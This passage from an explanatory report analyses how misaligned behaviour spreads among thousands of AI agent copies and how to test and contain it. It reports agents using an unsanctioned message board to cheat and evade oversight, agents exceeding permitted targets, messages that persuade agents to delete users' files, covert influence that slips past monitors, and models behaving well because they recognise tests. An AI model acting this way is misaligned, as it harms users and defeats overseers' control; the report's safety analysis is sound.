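Suppose a bad instruction reaches ten of the coding company's agents, and each affected agent messages 20 others. If 4% of the recipients adopt the instruction and pass it on, *R* is 0.8. The ten agents affect eight more, who affect about six more, and the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. If 6% adopt it, *R* is 1.2 and each round is larger than the last.

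| | *R* = 0.8 | *R* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Newly affected in round 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Newly affected in round 10 | about 1 | about 60 |
| Total after round 10 | about 46 | about 320 |
| Final total among 5,000 copies | about 50 | about 1,600 |

With an *R* of 1.2, the final total is only about 1,600 because the spread slows as more messages reach copies that are already affected. Without that slowing, the total would grow without limit. The 1,600 figure assumes copies choose their contacts at random.

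The company could exceed its limit of 50 serious failures an hour even if *R* is below 1. With an *R* of 0.8, a shared trigger that makes 11 copies fail would lead to about 55 failures in total, which could all happen within an hour if the copies read their messages quickly. The company therefore has to consider both how many copies a trigger could affect at the start and how far the behaviour then spreads.

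An *R* above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak either. If the number of copies that each one affects varies at random around an average of 1.2, an outbreak that begins with one copy dies out about 69% of the time. The outbreaks in five trials would all die out about 15% of the time, so a few harmless trials are weak evidence that the behaviour can't spread. The average can also hide a few copies with far more influence than the rest, such as the agent that handed out a tenth of the assignments at OpenAI.

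### Messages and shared documents

The formula fits private messages best, because an affected copy has to contact each new one. With a shared document, one copy can affect many others without contacting any of them. Suppose a copy adds bad advice to a guide that 600 copies read in the next hour, and 10% of them act on it. That causes 60 serious failures, although none of the 60 copies passed anything on. The damage depends on how many copies read the guide, and the advice stays in the guide after the company stops the copy that wrote it.

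OpenAI's message board was more like a shared document than a chain of private messages. Agents mostly found it on their own, and many more joined when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Its growth therefore depended partly on how many agents went looking, not only on how many were already there.

A codebase can combine both kinds of spread. If a copy finds an unsafe shortcut in one file and imitates it in another, it creates a second example for other copies to find. No copy has tried to persuade another, and a monitor that checks only messages would not detect the spread. But a document or codebase usually has a change history, so engineers can find the original error and correct it for all later readers. They can't remove a message from the context of a copy that has already read it, although they can restart the copy.

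Papadopoulos and colleagues compared ways for agents to store a message between sessions. Pairs of agents exchanged messages, then each agent lost its context and kept only its files. The researchers used a language model to write and improve messages with instructions to perform an action, save the message and pass it on. When an agent saved the message in the file that the software automatically adds to the agent's standing instructions, it infected its next contact 55% of the time. When it saved the message in another file, the rate was 17%, mainly because it often ignored or overlooked the message in its next session.

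By the formula, the message could keep spreading if each agent met two others in the first case or six in the second. The coding company should therefore check which files its agents load automatically and whether they can edit those files. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns in its full title that removing memory may not be enough. Agents without memory could still read a shared codebase.

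### How constrained is spread?

Researchers and developers disagree about how far harmful behaviour could spread before somebody noticed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, argues that strong constraints limit spread inside the company. If something unusual in one copy's context made it misaligned, it would have to edit code, send internal messages or ask users to post something for it to affect other copies. These channels all carry text that automatic monitors or employees read. If a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it.

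Anthropic also expects that a first attempt would probably fail to spread far and would still be detected. It acknowledges exceptions, since copies might write in a code that monitors can't read, find a channel that nobody watches or communicate over the open internet. Anthropic considered these risks low for this model, partly because it wasn't very widely deployed. The argument covers only attacks that take days, or damage that people can reverse.

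Three months later, OpenAI's agents found a channel outside their intended means of communication. Anthropic's argument concerns another company's model and assumes safeguards that OpenAI had left out of its tests, so this doesn't refute it. But it shows that noticing such a channel is not enough, because OpenAI staff came across the message board in May and again in June, and the run they noticed in June continued. A safety case that relies on somebody finding unusual messages also has to explain why that person would recognise the danger and have the authority to stop the agents. The attack also spread quickly, with most of the active agents joining within hours on 11 July, well inside the few days that Anthropic's argument allows.

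Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the best evidence that spread is easy to reduce. In one of their experiments, six agents worked on a coding project, and one was instructed to spread an ideology by private message. Concern for whales spread in every model they tested it on. The belief that AI should dominate people also spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideologies spread much less when the instructed agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

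In longer chains, the content often changed. One message about the rights of AI systems gradually lost its argument, and only the practice of passing on a tradition survived. The messages that lasted tended to include an instruction for each reader to copy them word for word. When Papadopoulos and colleagues made agents communicate through a simulated social network, messages alone failed to spread. The researchers also found no evidence of a message spreading very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

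The most effective defence was a short paragraph in each agent's standing instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. Almost no agents with the warning became infected, and the warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. The warning reduced *p* in the formula almost to zero.

The results about actions are less comforting for the coding company than those about ideologies. A message that made agents delete a user's files spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because it described the files as rubbish that a previous user had left behind. Copies of Haiku had rejected every openly harmful ideology, so a test using only such ideologies would miss this weakness. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as Haiku, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune, so the company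 can't assume that a newer or more capable model is safe.

The warning may also fail against more ordinary influence. It describes messages that promote their own spread, but many messages on OpenAI's board offered something useful to a stuck agent. Anderson makes the related point that defence may have been easy in these experiments because the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate. And a warning about messages would do little about an unsafe pattern in shared code.

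*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of influence that may be harder to filter. As Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it, an affected agent can shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side noticing. The messages need not mention the behaviour, so a monitor that searches for suspicious content might find nothing. This would undermine the part of Anthropic's argument that relies on people or monitors reading the text. But such an effect could exist without being able to cause a large outbreak, so Anthropic would still need to measure its *R*.

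Anderson thinks AI companies and outside assessors underestimate the chance of "sudden turns", in which many copies become misaligned at about the same time. The copies could persuade one another, or all encounter the same trigger in a shared code repository. He thinks this is less dangerous than copies that have secretly planned to act together, and he considers Anthropic's overall assessment of present risk broadly reasonable. He is mainly concerned about how well its arguments will hold up as models improve and companies train them to work in groups.

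Anderson's case is strongest for shared environments. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested persuasion, and their defences make that route look manageable for now. Anderson himself says it isn't yet clear how strong the effect of persuasion is at OpenAI. But the defences don't address a document or code pattern that affects thousands of readers at once, and Anthropic's argument deals mainly with a copy trying to spread something to others.

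### Estimating spread from records

To estimate *R*, the coding company has to tell copying from independent invention, which is difficult. On 9 July, one of the agents at OpenAI set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently without having seen the first. Wijk and colleagues traced the earliest clear case of copying to a later agent, which looked at an existing mailbox and then made its own. Someone who only counted mailboxes would have mistaken some independent inventions for copying.

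The company should record what each copy had read before it first showed the behaviour. Suppose 6% of copies that read another copy's note about skipping a slow test then skip it themselves, compared with 2% of similar copies that never saw the note. Reading the note therefore raises the rate by only four percentage points. If each affected copy writes a note that 15 others read, *R*, the average number of new cases each case causes, is 15 × 0.04, or 0.6. One case then leads to an average of 2.5 cases in total, including the first. Using the full 6% would give an *R* of 0.9 and a total of ten.

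The two groups have to be alike in other ways. Copies that are stuck are more likely both to search for notes and to skip a test, just as the agents that found OpenAI's board were already trying to cheat. The company can avoid this problem by hiding a random selection of harmless notes from some copies and comparing those copies with the ones that could see the notes. It should estimate the effect of each channel separately, because a figure for private messages is of little use in predicting the effect of a guide that 600 copies read in an hour.

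## Testing a population before it is deployed

Before the coding company puts 5,000 agents to work, it can run them in a test environment and count the serious failures. If the agents are good, there will be very few, possibly none. The company therefore needs to know how strong the evidence for safety is when a test finds no failures.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose each task has the same chance *p* of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tasks all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising, and the usual standard of surprise is a chance of 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

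*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For 30,000 clean tasks the limit is 1 in 10,000. The company's agents do a million tasks a day, so there could be 100 serious failures a day, ten times as many as the company's claim permits. The claim's limit of 1 in 100,000 needs 300,000 clean tasks, and the stricter limit of 8 per million for copies working alone needs 375,000.

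One failure in *n* tasks raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. The company could therefore accept one failure if it ran about 593,000 tasks, but it has to choose the number of tasks before it starts. If it stops at 375,000 after a clean run but extends the test to 593,000 after one failure, the chance of passing an agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%. It is worse to change something small after each failed test, start again and report only the last run. If the changes achieve nothing, an agent at the limit has an even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts.

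The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only 80% of them, the true limit is a quarter higher.

### Copies do not multiply the evidence about shared causes

The company could complete its 300,000 tasks in a little over seven hours by running all 5,000 copies at once. But every copy would then have the same standing instructions, tool versions and date. A clean result would be good evidence about that combination, but close to a single trial as evidence about the next change to the standing instructions. With *n* = 1, the exact formula gives a limit of 95%, so one clean condition would not rule out 95% of such conditions causing a mass failure.

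The strength of the evidence about shared causes therefore depends on how many distinct shared conditions the company has tried. The table divides 300,000 runs in five ways and assumes that none fails. The last column gives the upper limit on the share of conditions that would make 1% of copies (50 in this population) fail.

| Shared conditions | Runs under each | Upper limit on the share of harmful conditions |
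|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 95% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.16% |

Going from 1,000 to 3,000 conditions only halves the limit, because if a condition makes 1% of copies fail, 100 runs will miss it more than a third of the time. Conditions also take more work to add than runs, since somebody has to write a plausible new instruction or build a different version of the test server, whereas another run takes only computing time.

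The conditions also have to differ in ways that matter. Thirty rewordings of one instruction about tidying up are probably closer to two or three conditions than to 30. The limits apply only to conditions like those tested, so they can be no better than the hazard analysis that supplied the list of conditions.

### What a few copies can reveal

The similarity between copies also makes some faults easy to find. An auditor who investigates ten random people in a workforce of 5,000 will almost certainly miss a lone embezzler, but a disposition in a model's weights is present in every copy, so testers can examine any of them. If the disposition appears in half of the runs where it could appear, five such runs have a 97% chance of revealing it, whether the population is 50 or five million.

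After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. At that rate, five runs would reveal the behavior at least once about 96% of the time. The hard part was thinking of the right situation to test, which OpenAI did after the attack. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, went beyond its target in 0% of cases. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. If there were no cases in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

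Rare behaviors are harder to find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. When 5,000 copies receive the same input, they in effect draw 5,000 random answers to it, so an input that looked safe in five runs may still cause at least one copy to fail.

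### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A query that produced no bad answers in testing might still have a one in 100 chance of producing one, or a one in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses the differences in this probability between queries to estimate how high it will get in a much larger set of queries.

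The tester first measures the elicitation probability *p* of perhaps 1,000 queries, and converts each into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The method then uses only the ten highest scores. Among extreme values, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall along a straight line:

ln(share of queries above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The tester fits *a* and *b* to the ten scores, extends the line to the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, and converts that score back to a probability.

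Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, and if the trend stays on a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5%, or about one time in 15, for the worst in a million. A test that elicits the behavior almost never can therefore still lead to a forecast of a substantial risk in deployment.

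Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly on Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across their various test and deployment sizes, forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is a clear improvement, but a tenfold error is large for a safety case, since a forecast of ten serious failures a day could turn out to be 100.

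The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. For the coding company, last month's tasks may be a fair sample of next month's until engineers notice that the new agent is better and start giving it harder work. In the experiments, deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, and a forecast based on ten queries can shift if a few of them change.

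The basic forecast gives the chance that at least one answer is bad, not the chance that 50 copies fail in the same hour. But suppose the "query" is an input that reaches every copy, and the company measures its elicitation probability across many different contexts. That probability is then the expected share of the population that fails, so a forecast of the worst of the next 90 shared inputs is a forecast of the worst mass failure over 90 days with one new input a day. Jones and colleagues didn't test this use. It would also need repeated sampling, because an agent's failure on a long task isn't a single phrase whose probability the tester can read off from the model. Their evidence on repeated sampling is more limited. For one model, they correctly predicted whether the worst probability would exceed 50% three times out of four.

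Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where plain sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of an AI company normally doesn't have.

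Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only prompts and answers. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate variations on them, repeat the process, and multiply the shares from each round. Three rounds that each keep a tenth, followed by one in which a fifth of the answers cross the danger line, give 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the behaviours tested were overlong and repetitive answers, and the prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

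OpenAI has made the test resemble the deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an older model, delete its last response and have the new model write a replacement. They studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, and where the two methods could be compared, this replay method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

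OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was about 21-fold. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A coding company that tests on a tidy replica of its servers should expect similar errors.

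Replay also helps with the problem that models can often tell when they are being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but it labelled nearly all conventional tests correctly. If one copy behaves well because it recognises a test, every other copy in that test has the same reason to behave well, so 300,000 clean runs could provide no more evidence than one.

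The method has two limitations that the company can't easily work around. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the company's limit for copies working alone, 1 in 125,000 tasks, is uncomfortably close to that. The standard replay also produces one response at a time, following a history that the older model wrote, so the new copies never interact with one another.

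### Why groups need testing at several sizes

If any two copies can interfere with each other, the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Ten copies form 45 pairs, 80 form 3,160, and 5,000 form about 12.5 million. Suppose each pair has a one in a million chance of a harmful conflict on any day. A group of ten would average one conflict in about 60 years, a group of 80 about one a year, and the full population of 5,000 would have 12 or 13 a day. These are upper estimates, because real agents won't all share files with one another, but they show how a small trial can have no conflicts only because it has few pairs, which won't be true of the full population.

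The best public example of testing a population before deployment is Anthropic's game-building trials, in which merging code got worse as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. Each group worked for 12 hours, with a virtual machine for every agent, a shared forum and one code repository. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposed changes and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were closed. Testing only groups of ten would have missed the decline. Anthropic also tried giving the agents set roles, or a chief executive who handed out assignments, but neither made much difference.

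The choice of measure also matters. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict by keeping to their own files, which Anthropic could not have learned from the share of changes merged. It noticed because it also measured how much of each agent's files other agents had written. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes merged.

A second Anthropic experiment compared agents working as a group with agents working separately. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview the same instructions, a forum and a set of 15 open-source projects, and asked them to find security vulnerabilities and review each other's findings. The group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens and the separate agents about three, which looks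 like a large benefit from coordination.

But the separate agents had been told to search only the core code, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the group found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods seem comparable per token. So it isn't clear that talking to one another helped much, and a larger budget and the freedom to choose where to look may explain most of the difference. The difference still matters for a safety case, because only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. A company that had judged the group's abilities from the separate agents would have missed the group's other 254. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where acting in parallel leaves defenders less time to respond.

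Groups can also do worse than one copy. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A panel of copies reviewing a change could fail in the same way and approve it when one copy with all the facts would have rejected it.

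### How swarm engineers combine their tests

Tests of robots also trade realism against the number of trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues used four methods to check whether five cloakroom robots would stay out of the red zone by the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each in a simple simulator, where robots recognised every object perfectly. They ran ten trials in a detailed simulator with friction and sensor noise, using the same code as the real robots. They fed data from both into a formal model that tracks only how many robots are in each state, such as searching or carrying. A program can check every path this model allows. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots.

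All four methods showed the robots breaking the rule, but to different degrees. In the detailed simulation, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds, compared with 73 in the real trials. Two or more robots were in the surrounding amber zone at once for an average of 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 in the trials. The simulation showed the problem but underestimated its size by up to a factor of four. There were only five real trials, and the cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, so I would not rely on the exact ratio.

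 The formal model also took its probabilities from the simulations, so agreement between those methods is not independent confirmation.

Formal checking suits the software around the model better than the model itself. A program can work through every order in which copies might claim, drop and retake tasks, provided it assumes each copy can do anything its permissions allow. The company can also simulate the population with 5,000 scripted stand-ins that wait, retry and give up at rates measured on real copies. These cost almost nothing to run and could expose a runaway queue, but they would miss any problem that depends on what a message means. Ariane 5's engineers also tested with stand-ins, and missed a fault in the software that the stand-ins replaced. The company therefore also needs to test real copies in a replica of its systems, and then run a small live trial.

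Before each more realistic test, the engineers should write down what they expect to see. If the result is four times worse than the forecast, they have learned how inaccurate the forecast was as well as how the agents behave, and they should allow for a similar error in their next forecast.

### A staged plan with stopping rules

The thresholds below are illustrative, but the company should fix its own before the first stage begins.

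| Stage | What the company runs | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal check | The task database, locks and permissions, with copies free to do anything permitted | No path leads to a state that the hazard analysis ruled out | Any path does |
| 2. Separate copies | 593,000 representative tasks | At most one serious failure | A second serious failure |
| 3. Shared conditions | 1,000 possible shared inputs, each in 300 contexts | No serious failures | Any serious failure, until replays show how many copies it would affect |
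| 4. Groups in a replica | 10, 80, 640 and 5,000 copies, with servers in proportion, ten runs at each size | Results match the forecast from the smaller sizes | A mass failure, or a pause order that takes more than five minutes |
| 5. Limited live use | 50 copies for a week, then 500 for a week | At most two serious failures in the second week | Three in the first week, or 13 in the second |

Stage 4 provides the weakest statistical evidence. Ten clean runs at one population size are compatible with a failure rate of 26%, so this stage can rule out only common group failures. The engineers can learn more from it by making conditions harsher than normal, for example by halving the servers' capacity or planting a bad instruction.

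In stage 5, 50 copies are too few to break the limit on more than 50 copies failing together. They complete about 70,000 tasks in a week, and an agent exactly at the claimed average rate would have three or more serious failures in only about 3% of such weeks. With 500 copies, the weekly total rises to 700,000 tasks. Two serious failures in that week would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 9 per million tasks, just inside the claim, while an agent at the claimed rate would have 13 or more in only about 3% of such weeks. A count from three to 12 is inconclusive, and the company should then stay at 500 copies for a further period, with a pass mark it has set in advance.

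Jones and colleagues also suggest that a developer could measure elicitation probabilities as new inputs arrive and use the forecasts to keep updating its estimate of how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The company could do this for shared inputs and stop expanding when the forecast for the worst input approaches 1% of copies.

After a stop, someone will change the agent, and the earlier results will then describe only the old version. A new standing instruction requires repeating at least stage 3, and new weights require starting again from stage 2.

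### How far system cards test groups

Published system cards contain little evidence of this kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's August survey found hardly any group tests, though it overlooked one sort of result. According to a table in R&D World (2026), Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 with one agent and 93.3 with several. The second score shows what a team can achieve, but not whether its members would fail together.

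The autumn cards mostly continue the earlier pattern. Anthropic's summary of its September card for Mythos 5.1 lists agent safety tests covering malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations, and resistance to instructions hidden in what an agent reads. These tests mainly concern a single agent. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which drew roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence for something like stage 2 of the plan.

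Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 may go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses one of its alignment sections under the label "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that the company now checks for some kind of group misbehaviour. To use such a result, an assessor would need to know the group sizes, the number of runs at each size and how many distinct environments the runs covered. Group size is a particular concern because the groups being used are growing quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model used 1,000 agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewriting the known proof so that a computer can check it). The largest groups in the game-building trials three months earlier had 80 agents.

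## Limiting and stopping a shared failure

Testing will miss some shared faults. The coding company therefore needs ways to keep a missed fault from making more than 50 of its 5,000 copies fail within an hour. Every remedy has a drawback during normal operation, mostly slower work or less available computing capacity, and several help with only one or two of the three routes to joint action.

### Staged release and recall

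In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few copies and watches them before giving it to more. A recall restores the old version. Together, these measures limit shared triggers that arrive as updates, such as new weights, standing instructions or tools.

The security company CrowdStrike did not use such stages when it released an update on 19 July 2024 for its Falcon sensor, which monitors customers' computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC that crashed Windows machines that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

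CrowdStrike released the sensor software in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But detection rules reached customers by a separate, faster path without those precautions. The coding company would have a similar gap if it tested new weights carefully but let anyone edit a help page that every copy reads.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a sensor version from February. The new type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of data, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four releases of such rules accepted any value for the 21st. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read data that wasn't there. The automatic check on new rules was also written for 21 pieces of data, so it approved the file. The sensor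 had passed through all its own release stages with the fault, because staging catches a fault only if something triggers it while few copies have the change.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't repair the ones that had crashed. It took until 29 July for CrowdStrike to report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. Similarly, if the coding company restores its old standing instructions, it won't recover deleted data, and copies in the middle of a task will still have the bad instructions in their contexts until the company restarts them.

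OpenAI ran a small trial before its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but the trial did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

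The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model that flatters people. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. It also suspects that several changes that had each looked good alone caused the sycophancy in combination. A staged release therefore needs a measure that would get worse if the fault were present, and the company has to stage the changes together rather than separately.

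It also has to wait long enough. Suppose the coding company gives each change to 40 copies first, so that the total stays below 50 even if all of them fail. A change that would cause 50 failures an hour across all copies would cause only 0.4 an hour among those 40. The company would have to wait about seven and a half hours for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. With 400 copies, the wait would be 45 minutes.

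Staging delays each change by most of a working day, which is acceptable for a dozen instruction changes a quarter but not for an urgent security fix. It also can't contain a failure triggered by a date, because every copy reaches that date at once, and 40 copies are too few to show whether the full population would overload a server.

### Separating copies into cells

A cell is a group of copies with its own test server, package store, repositories and message channels, and no access to those of other cells. Cells address direct influence between copies and influence through the shared environment. If the coding company divides its 5,000 copies into 50 cells of 100, the effect depends on how the failure starts.

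| Event | Copies affected without cells | Copies affected with 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| A bad instruction spreads from ten copies in one cell, each affecting 1.2 others at first | about 1,600 | about 50, and at most 100 |
| The same instruction starts in ten different cells | about 1,600 | at most 1,000 |
| A queue for one test server runs out of control | up to 5,000 | up to 100 |
| A date makes 5% of copies fail | 250 | 250 |
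| A fault in the weights makes every copy fail on a shared input | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Cells make no difference in the last two rows because every cell has the same weights and the same calendar. Cells may even make such a failure harder to notice. The date fault causes only about five failures in each cell, and someone responsible for a single cell might dismiss them. The company therefore has to add up failures across cells.

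A cell of 100 is also too big to guarantee that failures stay within the company's limit, since all 100 copies could fail within an hour. Cells of 40 would leave some room for unrelated failures elsewhere.

Smaller cells need more spare capacity. Suppose each of 5,000 copies needs a place on a test server 10% of the time, independently of the others. One shared server with 564 places would cover demand up to three standard deviations above the average. If the copies were split into fifty cells of 100, each with its own server, each server would need 19 places to meet the same standard, or 950 in total, because a busy cell can't use another cell's idle places. Copies in different cells also can't share useful discoveries, and two cells can't work on the same repository without reopening a channel between them.

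Separating the copies is less effective if the list of what they share is incomplete. At OpenAI, for example, the agents had separate sandboxes but shared a package store.

### Capping total activity and staggering its timing

A cap limits how often all the copies together can take a particular action. For example, the database could accept at most 40 commands to delete a table in any 60 minutes and hold the rest for an engineer. A cap works for all three routes because it applies whatever made the copies send the commands. Capping was also among the more effective remedies in Kohli's simulated market. The company should count over a rolling hour, because if the count reset on the hour, copies could delete 40 tables just before 11:00 and another 40 just after.

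How often the cap delays legitimate work depends on how close normal activity comes to it. If copies delete an average of 12 tables an hour for good reasons, they will practically never reach a cap of 40. If the average is 35, they will try to delete more than 40 in about one hour in six, and the cap will delay the excess.

A cap covers only the actions that somebody thought to list. A cap on deleting tables, for example, does not stop a copy from ruining one by overwriting every row. Rationing an action can also make copies compete for it, as Anthropic's agents did. The database should therefore hold each copy's request in a queue, so that a copy gains nothing by asking again.

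Staggering means spreading similar actions over time. It helps with overloads, and with shared triggers when the company controls the timing. If an end-of-month job makes 5% of 5,000 copies fail, running it everywhere at midnight causes 250 failures at once, while spreading it evenly over eight hours causes about 31 an hour. If the job makes every copy fail, the company would need to spread it over 100 hours to keep failures to 50 an hour, so it also needs a way to stop the remaining runs.

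When copies' jobs are staggered, ordinary software should pick the times, because copies asked to pick a random minute may well pick the same one, like the agents that gave their code branches the same name. The main drawback is delay, and some jobs, such as replacing a stolen password, can't wait. Staggering also can't help when an outside event sets the time.

### How US markets redesigned their pauses

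A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in a day, and have adjusted them several times since. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, describes this history.

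The first pause came in October 1997, when the Dow had fallen only about 4.5%. Prices kept falling after trading resumed, and a second pause closed the market for the day. The industry decided that the limits were too low and raised the lowest to 10%. That was too high for the crash of May 2010, when the index fell about 9%. The rule also allowed no pause at the lowest limit after 2:30 p.m., and the steepest fall began at 2:32.

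The exchanges then lowered the levels to 7%, 13% and 20% and measured them on the broader S&P 500 index. They extended the hours for the first two levels to 3:25 p.m. and shortened the pauses at those levels to 15 minutes. At 20%, trading stops for the day.

From June 2010, a sharp move in one share's price set off a five-minute pause in trading that share. But the pause began only after a trade, so a single mistaken trade could cause one. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, which began in April 2013. Exchanges now block any trade outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and they pause trading only if the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds. A similar rule would be useful for copies of an AI model, since it stops the suspicious action first and leaves everything else running.

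### Do the pauses work?

The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and each fall triggered a pause in trading. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the pauses calmed the market without causing harm. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each pause. The WFE, an international industry body for exchanges, also found that selling pressure eased after the pauses.

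The main objection to circuit breakers is the magnet effect: traders may rush to sell before a pause traps them, which would make the pause more likely. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes research by the finance professor Hui Chen and three co-authors, who examined trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a breaker's limit, prices became more volatile and trading increased. China introduced a breaker with a 5% limit in January 2016. It paused the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it.

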